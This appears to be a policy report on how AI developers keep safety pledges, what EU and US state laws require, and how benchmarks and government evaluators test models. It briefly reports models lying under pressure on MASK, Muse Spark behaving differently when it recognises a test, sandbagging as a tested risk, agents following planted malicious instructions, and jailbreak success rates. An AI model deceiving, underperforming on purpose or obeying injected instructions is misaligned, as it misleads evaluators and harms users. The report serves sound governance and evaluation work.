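The boldest promise in the pledge was not to develop or deploy a model if a company couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause unilaterally. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026.

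Whether this breaks the Seoul pledge is debatable. Signers agreed that their approaches to the eight commitments "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly, so a company can argue that it has revised its approach rather than broken the pledge. But if a company can revise even the promise to stop, the promise restrains it only as long as it chooses. A commitment to pause that depends on competitors is also much weaker than the one in the Seoul text, which has no such condition.

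The retreat could also spread to developers with weak ties to the AI safety community. Three of these four companies supplied the template that the others copied, and the weaker version is just as easy to copy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

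### The White House pledges and other promises

The record on earlier pledges was similarly mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed the 2023 pledges. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Amazon and Meta scored 67%, NVIDIA 50% and Cohere 43%.

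The results were worse on dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published red-teaming that covered every risk area in the pledge. By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Eleven got no points for protecting model weights. However, companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of these pledges, and some had good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it.

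The Seoul organisers partly solved this problem by asking every signer to publish a document by a set date. Outsiders could then see within days who had missed the deadline. But a document is one of the easiest things a company can promise, and the pledge set no similar deadline for publishing test results.

At Bletchley, four developers had made a more demanding promise to let governments test their models before release. Almost six months later, three had reportedly not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Unlike publishing a policy, giving outsiders early access can delay a launch or expose trade secrets.

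Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven companies to sign the White House pledges averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the pledges better. That supports the self-selection argument, at least for the White House pledges.

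The gap was even larger between the Frontier Model Forum's six members at the time, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, compared with six of the other fourteen signers. This is consistent with imitation among peers, since the Forum publishes guidance on writing frameworks and its members can watch one another closely. But these companies are also among the richest and most closely watched in the industry, and their size could explain both why they joined the Forum and why they kept more of their promises.

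## Legal duties in the European Union and US states

A company that broke its Seoul promises risked little more than bad publicity. Legal duties followed in August 2025, when the EU began to require safety tests for the most advanced models, and in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027.

EU law requires developers to test their models. The state laws mostly require them to publish a plan, follow it and report the results, but let them decide what the plan contains. A developer could therefore comply with California law while running much weaker tests than the EU expects.

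### The European duty to test

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match the most advanced models on the market. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and document the results. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is almost $5 billion. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

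The Act gives little detail about the tests, so the voluntary Code of Practice provides it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess before release: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testers have to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a relevant attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

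Signatories also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and they may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. These requirements are close to the full standard for thorough testing, and some published testing falls short of that standard. In July 2026, for instance, xAI ran its multiple-choice questions on weapons knowledge with Grok 4.5's safeguards switched on, although it may have sent the EU's AI Office results from more thorough tests.

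The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities, so the developer still has to run some tests.

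The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have been through the Code's full assessment. Newer Chinese open-weight models are better at hacking than Mistral's Large 4, but Mistral could use one as a reference model only if its developer had completed that assessment and reported it to the AI Office.

### State laws that let companies choose their tests

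California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders.

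SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test, elicitation method or threshold, but a company breaks the law if it skips a test that its framework promises. The law therefore creates a duty to test, but each company decides what that duty covers, which gives companies a reason to promise less. When xAI removed the numerical limits and the list of tests from its framework in June 2026, it also removed most of what California could have enforced. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but the law allows changes that weaken the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the European fines.

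SB 53 also covers less hacking than the Code does. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", whereas the Code includes models that make attacks easier for human criminals. Most of the hacking scores published by Mistral and Z.ai relate to the risk of models helping human criminals.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, 2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the state could later set more specific testing requirements.

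Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. But the auditors will check whether each company follows its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company could therefore pass without running a virology test if it never promised to run one.

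| Law | Main duties begin | Duty to test | Outside check | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | State-of-the-art tests before release | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Tests promised in the company's framework | None required | Public |
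| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Tests promised in the company's framework | None required | Public and state regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Tests promised in the company's framework | Annual audit of compliance | Public, including audit reports |

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. The three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original training run. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500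 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a model above the compute threshold must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

Meta easily passes the revenue test. It reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3 model, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Meta hasn't disclosed how many it used for Muse Spark, but it included the 10^26 threshold in its framework, which suggests it expects some models to cross it.

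xAI is very probably covered everywhere. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the estimate could be several times too high and Grok 4 would still be over both lines. Revenue is not in doubt either, since SpaceX's now counts as an affiliate's.

Mistral's Large 4 could be above or below the European threshold, but California's main duties almost certainly don't apply. To reach California's 10^26-operation threshold in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, Mistral would have needed about 340 trillion tokens, which would have taken ten to twenty months to process on the chips it used.

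DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek's later models may exceed the threshold. Open weights would not exempt those that do, because the AI Act's relief for open-source models does not extend to models with systemic risk. Enforcement would be harder, though, because the AI Office can fine a company but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

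| Developer | EU line: 10^25 operations | State lines: 10^26 operations and $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Crossed by Llama 3 | Revenue far above; compute for Muse models undisclosed |
| xAI | Very probably crossed | Very probably both crossed |
| Mistral | Large 4 could be on either side | Compute almost certainly below |
| DeepSeek | V3 below; later models unclear | V3 far below; later models unclear |

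### Leading models below the American line

The higher threshold tracks ability poorly. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Commenters in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) add that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

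Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a risk assessment for it. Anthropic published system cards for its Claude models anyway, but a less willing company could release an equally capable model and have no duties to California for it. This gap matters more for developers that follow the leaders, because as training methods improve, they can reach the same ability later with less computing power. Some could stay below the threshold permanently while their models become more dangerous.

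A lower threshold would cover more companies, and the Code's chairs were already concerned that the current one would cover too many. They wrote their chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or use measures of capability. In the US, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold because it would eventually cover start-ups.

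Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models' abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring, and AI's part in developing new systems. Radar Digital's account of the data shows why a single measure is not enough. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.

But with a capability threshold, regulators would need test results to know which companies have to test. One solution is to require a few cheap benchmarks from every sizeable developer, and deeper tests only from those that score high, much as Microsoft screens its own models. California may soon reconsider its definitions, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to them by 1 January 2027.

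### Who signed the Code

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", while the Code normally requires outside testing. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and has less guidance on how to do so. Meta later hired Apollo Research and Irregular to test Muse Spark, so it evidently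 didn't object to outside testing in principle.

### Legal dates and company documents

Several companies published documents close to the dates when legal duties took effect. xAI published its first full framework and the Grok 4 card 18 days after the EU duties began. Between late December 2025 and early April 2026, around the time SB 53 took effect, xAI published its next framework revision, Amazon published its Nova 2.0 Lite results, and Microsoft and Meta published new frameworks.

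Some companies may have prepared even earlier. In July 2025, SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. xAI's framework of August 2025 used the same two figures.

The federal government was meanwhile trying to weaken state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI rules that they considered burdensome. xAI and Meta still updated their frameworks, so apparently they either expected California's law to survive or thought compliance was easy.

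The law explains the timing of tests much less well. Meta ran its Llama 3 uplift trials more than a year before any of these duties began. Since SB 53 took effect, large developers have had to publish a risk summary no later than the launch of a new frontier model. By that standard, xAI's card for Grok 4.5 and Meta's full report on Muse Spark were both late, and Grok 4.7 apparently had no card.

These delays don't prove violations, because the companies haven't disclosed how much computing power they used, and a short notice elsewhere on their websites might satisfy the law. But Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than its predecessor and is probably well over the threshold. If xAI published no equivalent summary, it seems to have broken the law, and the California attorney general's response would show how much legal pressure there is.

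### Where the rules came from

People from the safety community helped write the European rules. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on catastrophic AI risk, chaired one of the groups behind the Code's safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was vice-chair of another. The chapter's material on helpful-only models, sandbagging and resistance to human control comes largely from the community's research. Its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. All three companies already had frameworks.

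In California, the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The sponsors of its less strict successor, SB 53, included the Secure AI Project, which people from the safety community founded. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and justified the law on the grounds that other developers' reporting was inconsistent. SB 53 therefore requires companies such as Meta and xAI to follow a practice that Anthropic and METR started.

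The two groups also overlap in carrying out the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, advises on implementing SB 53. One of its writers has since joined the California agency that receives companies' safety reports. Two have moved to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and another to Anthropic. These moves came after the law passed, so they are weak evidence about its origins, but they suggest that the community will influence how California applies it.

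Legal pressure thus partly spreads the safety community's ideas. When xAI takes its list of risks from the Code, it uses a list that community members helped draft, even if nobody from the community works at xAI. Still, a law can reach companies that would never have hired an adviser or invited an evaluator.

Legislators also had their own reasons, and they often refused what the AI safety community wanted. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that group's recommendations for the main provisions of SB 53. Lawmakers then dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. *California's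 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York lawmakers also brought their frontier AI law closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul found the original RAISE Act too broad and not specific enough. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the final text replaced much of it with California's law.

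The laws also have purposes that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, largely as a product-safety law that would also protect fundamental rights. Companies that follow the Code are still expected to consider discrimination, privacy and the environment when they look for systemic risks. SB 53 begins work on a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Illinois added an anonymous reporting process for employees and access to the attorney general's workplace hotline, which reflects an older concern with workers' rights.

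Broad political support is further evidence that legislators weren't simply following a small community. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker presented the law as a way to lead on "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The safety community and the leading companies supplied much of the technical content, but many politicians with no ties to either wanted binding rules.

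Incidents are now adding to the pressure. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside that category. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards specify tests, California will move from enforcing companies' own plans towards a duty to test, as in Europe.

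## Advisers, recruits and shared benchmarks

An adviser, a new employee or a freely downloadable test can also bring safety-community ideas into a company, more directly than law does. Dates help show how much each mattered. A practice that began before a person arrived can't be due to that person, and one that continues after they leave no longer depends on them.

### Dan Hendrycks at xAI and Scale AI

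Hendrycks began advising xAI when it launched publicly in July 2023 (Peters and Roth, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, 2023). The post paid $1 a year with no equity, according to a profile from a Singapore AI conference (SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025). In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, for $12 a year and no equity (Goldman, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, 2024). It is unclear whether he still advises xAI.

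xAI published its draft framework 19 months after he arrived and its first test results after 25 months, following a summit deadline, public criticism and a new European law. He told critics in July 2025 that xAI had already tested Grok 4, so he may have been able to get tests run but not published.

There is better evidence that he influenced which tests xAI chose. The company's February 2025 draft already included the honesty test MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). But Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) published *The MASK Benchmark* only in March, and the VCT became public in April. Someone must have told xAI about both tests early, and Hendrycks, who co-wrote both, is the most likely person. But xAI could have learned about them in other ways. SecureBio could have offered developers early access to the VCT, and xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba had already worked with Hendrycks on another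 test.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced that test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, jointly supervised the work. The paper came out in March 2024, eight months before Hendrycks became Scale's adviser, so the appointment formalised an existing collaboration.

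Hendrycks had an obvious conflict of interest, because he advised xAI and wrote tests that it had to pass. But his pay was negligible, and Grok 2 lied on 63% of the MASK questions, the highest rate among the ten models in the paper's main list. He faced a more serious complaint in 2024, when he helped draft California's SB 1047 while holding a stake in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing models. He said he would sell the stake.

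Without Hendrycks, xAI would probably have found another adviser from the same community, given Musk's long interest in AI safety. xAI would also have needed a framework under the Seoul pledge, whoever advised it. Another adviser might well have chosen WMDP and the VCT, which other developers also use, but would have been less likely to suggest a release limit based on MASK.

### Departures from xAI

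Ba, who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the company's twelve founders had gone by then. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there, had also left by that month. In a farewell post quoted by DEV Community, Mu credited the team with xAI's first official framework and first model cards. Mu had written HarmBench, a test of refusals, with several of Li and colleagues. xAI therefore had ties to the Center for AI Safety's circle through its staff as well as its adviser, Hendrycks, which makes his own effect harder to isolate.

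Some former employees say xAI had little interest in safety. One, speaking anonymously, told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that there was none "whatsoever" in the company, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). The claim that xAI did no safety work at all is hard to reconcile with the Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, which had the company's most extensive tests for loss of control, though staff who had since left may have done some of that work.

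The Grok 4.6 card, which xAI published six months after Ba left, is a better test of whether the practice took root. The company still reported VCT and MASK scores, and it gave outside testers an unrestricted version of the model. However, it had stopped publishing human baselines and numerical limits, and it released Grok 4.7 a month later, apparently without a card. Running the tests seems to have become routine at xAI, at least for a while, but the company had not made a routine of stating publicly what a bad result would mean.

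### From Scale AI to Meta

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired Wang to lead a new "superintelligence" team (O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025). Summer Yue, Scale's vice-president of research, joined Meta in July to work on alignment and safety (TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge*, 2025). By late August Meta had hired at least six people from Scale for its safety and evaluations team, according to Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025).

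Yue had co-written both WMDP and MASK. Eight months after that count of recruits, she was the contact for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, whose summary of results includes WMDP, the VCT and MASK. Meta had thus acquired people who had worked closely with the Center for AI Safety, though it had not recruited from the centre itself. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals in AI, so safety was probably not the main reason for the deal. If so, much of its new testing expertise was a by-product of a commercial investment.

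Meta tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 and wrote its first framework before these recruits joined, so their arrival can't explain that work. It is a plausible cause of the later tests for loss of control and of the outside test by Apollo Research.

Meta could probably have found someone similar to Yue. It could afford almost any safety researcher, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have brought many of the same concerns. TBPN Digest reports that Yue had spent years at Google DeepMind. But the kind of person Meta chose still mattered. ByteDance put a former head of platform responsibility in charge of its new safety department, and a similar choice at Meta would probably have led to more work on offensive content and less on sandbagging.

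Meta has continued to recruit from this circle. In June 2026 it hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three of the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, along with some of its staff (Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Song and Koyejo had published with Hendrycks, and Li had worked on HarmBench. They arrived too late to influence the Muse Spark report, but they make Meta's testing less dependent on the people from Scale.

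### Buying expertise and doing without it

A company can also hire a contractor. Amazon's biology tests came from Nemesys Insights, which also built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported that work through the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. Amazon belongs to the Forum, so it had ready access to specialists through its own industry. It is unknown whether recruits from the safety community also shaped testing at Amazon, Microsoft or NVIDIA.

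It is also unclear whether Mistral has employed such people. Its founders left Google DeepMind and Meta before either company had a safety framework, so they are unlikely to have brought an established testing routine with them. Mistral may have hired safety specialists since then, so a shortage of them is only a possible explanation for its lack of published biology tests.

### Who built the three tests

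The VCT shows how closely the safety community and the industry now work together. Its developers came mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, according to the Center's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, but the AI Safety Fund provided money. Open Philanthropy later gave SecureBio $37,000 to compare AI models with groups of experts instead of individuals (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). A company that adopts the test could therefore be following the safety community, its own industry or both.

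| | WMDP | VCT | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and many academics | Mainly SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Known funding | Cost over $200,000; no overall funder named | AI Safety Fund | No funder named |
| Access | Public | Safety teams, regulators and academics | 1,000 examples public, 500 withheld |
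| What it measures | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking | Practical virology troubleshooting | Willingness to lie under pressure |
| Format | Four-option multiple choice | Choosing every true statement | Free answers that an AI model interprets |
| Known users with weaker ties, or only partial ones | xAI, Meta | xAI, Meta, Amazon, Reflection AI | xAI, Meta |

The last row is a minimum, because other developers may have reported scores that attracted little attention.

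### What a free test saves

Writing a good set of questions about weapons is slow and expensive. The specialists who built WMDP first worked out how an attacker might use a model at each stage of making a weapon or breaking into a network. They then wrote 4,157 questions about knowledge close to the dangerous steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and outside lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with export controls.

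A developer that downloads WMDP avoids all of this. It pays only to run the questions, a computer can mark the answers, and the developer can compare its model's score with those of other models. Free tests let xAI cover biology in its first model card with three existing sets: WMDP, the VCT and BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

But a company won't necessarily run a test just because it is free. In June 2025, when WMDP had been freely available for 15 months, Ho and Berg reviewed eight leading developers and found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had tested for biological risks. xAI, the only one of the four with an adviser and a co-founder who had helped write such tests, published its first results two months later. This fits the idea that a company uses a free test only if someone inside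 it wants to, though xAI was also facing public criticism and new legal duties in Europe.

### Why the result can be thin

WMDP is most useful for ruling out danger. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and Berg compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz and consider the VCT much more informative, because it covers practical problems that are seldom in textbooks.

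The test has also become too easy. In the original paper, Yi-34B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese developer 01.AI, scored 76.3% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Grok 4 reached 87% in 2025 and Muse Spark 88.4% in 2026, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

The problem is clearer in hacking. In Meta's comparison, Muse Spark scored 89.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.1%. But Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking puzzles on the first attempt, while Opus 4.6 solved 93% of a nearly identical set. A developer that ran only the multiple-choice questions would have missed most of that difference.

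Public questions can also end up in training data, or become familiar enough that a model recognises the test. Ren and colleagues kept a third of the MASK examples private to help detect this. Meta found that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour mainly on external tests with public materials. That is one reason for a company to keep some private tests of its own.

MASK avoids the multiple-choice format, and people who checked 150 of its examples agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. But it measures a tendency to lie, so it can't replace tests of what a model can do. Ren and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, telling the model to be honest in its system prompt, which made two older Llama models about 9 to 12 percentage points more honest. They warned that this was not enough, but xAI relied on the same remedy for Grok 4.

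Developers with closer ties to the safety community also rely heavily on question sets. Ho and Berg estimated that such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies differ in what they add to them. Meta worked with Faculty on 44 weapons tasks for Muse Spark, whereas the biology results in xAI's first card came entirely from question sets. Any developer with access to a benchmark can copy it, but designing new tasks takes specialists and time.

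Meta and xAI could still have published biology scores if WMDP and the VCT had never existed. Meta also used parts of LAB-Bench, a test set from the research organisation FutureHouse covering ordinary laboratory skills such as working with DNA sequences. But FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities, so a high score would have been weaker evidence about weapons risk. MASK would have been harder to replace, because Ren and colleagues knew of no other large public test that distinguished lying from being wrong. Without it, xAI might have chosen a different measure for loss of control, or left its first framework without a numerical limit for that risk.

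## Tests by governments and independent evaluators

Others can test a developer's models even if the developer runs no dangerous capability tests itself. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any government or private evaluator with enough hardware can test the model without asking permission. If the weights are unpublished, outsiders can only test the model through the developer's service, with its filters running. To test it before release, or with the filters off, they need the developer's consent or a legal power such as the one the EU's AI Office gained in August 2026.

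DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral publish the weights of leading models, so outsiders can test them freely. xAI keeps its leading models closed, as Meta has done since Muse Spark.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were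 working with, such as instructions to send phishing emails.

CAISI has since tested newer models from three Chinese companies, the last of them jointly with UK AISI.

| Model | Results published | Hacking result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025, five weeks after release | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5, 73.5%; Claude Opus 4, 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026, within weeks of release | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5, 71%; Claude Opus 4.6, 46% |
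| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026, three weeks after release | 21.4% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview, 57.2%; GPT-5.5, 40.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026, one week after release | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 ExploitBench tasks | Strongest models, 20 of 41 on average |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, and the two had the same Cybench score. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better overall. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months.

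CAISI based its estimate on a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students, giving each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high.

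The eight-month figure is poor evidence about dangerous capabilities, though. Only one of the nine benchmarks behind V4 Pro's score tested hacking, and CAISI estimated the model's result from a subset of that benchmark's tasks. The other eight covered programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

The larger gap is in biology. None of the four evaluations in the table measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. The governments' published tests therefore don't make up for the lack of published biology results from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

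### What the testers could and couldn't run

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on rented cloud servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out a faulty setup. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, which it tested before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests on that model because of how it was hosted.

One of those tests was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized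 for triggering security alerts. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports.

CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer filters switched off to measure their full ability. It left refusal training in place for every model, although it could have removed GLM-5.2's by modifying the downloaded weights. This probably made little difference to hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. A biology test run the same way could badly understate the help an attacker would get from a model after removing its refusal training.

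### Security findings and national rivalry

CAISI can be criticized for mixing security testing with promotion of American AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The same evaluation covered prices, download counts and how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Censorship matters to users but doesn't affect whether a model can help an attacker.

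The comparison of safeguards for GLM-5.2 also favours the American models. CAISI tested those with the outer filters that public users face, but tested the Chinese models as downloaded weights, without them. Testing the weights is the right way to assess misuse by criminals, who can download them too, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own service. CAISI concedes that tests of that service might give different results.

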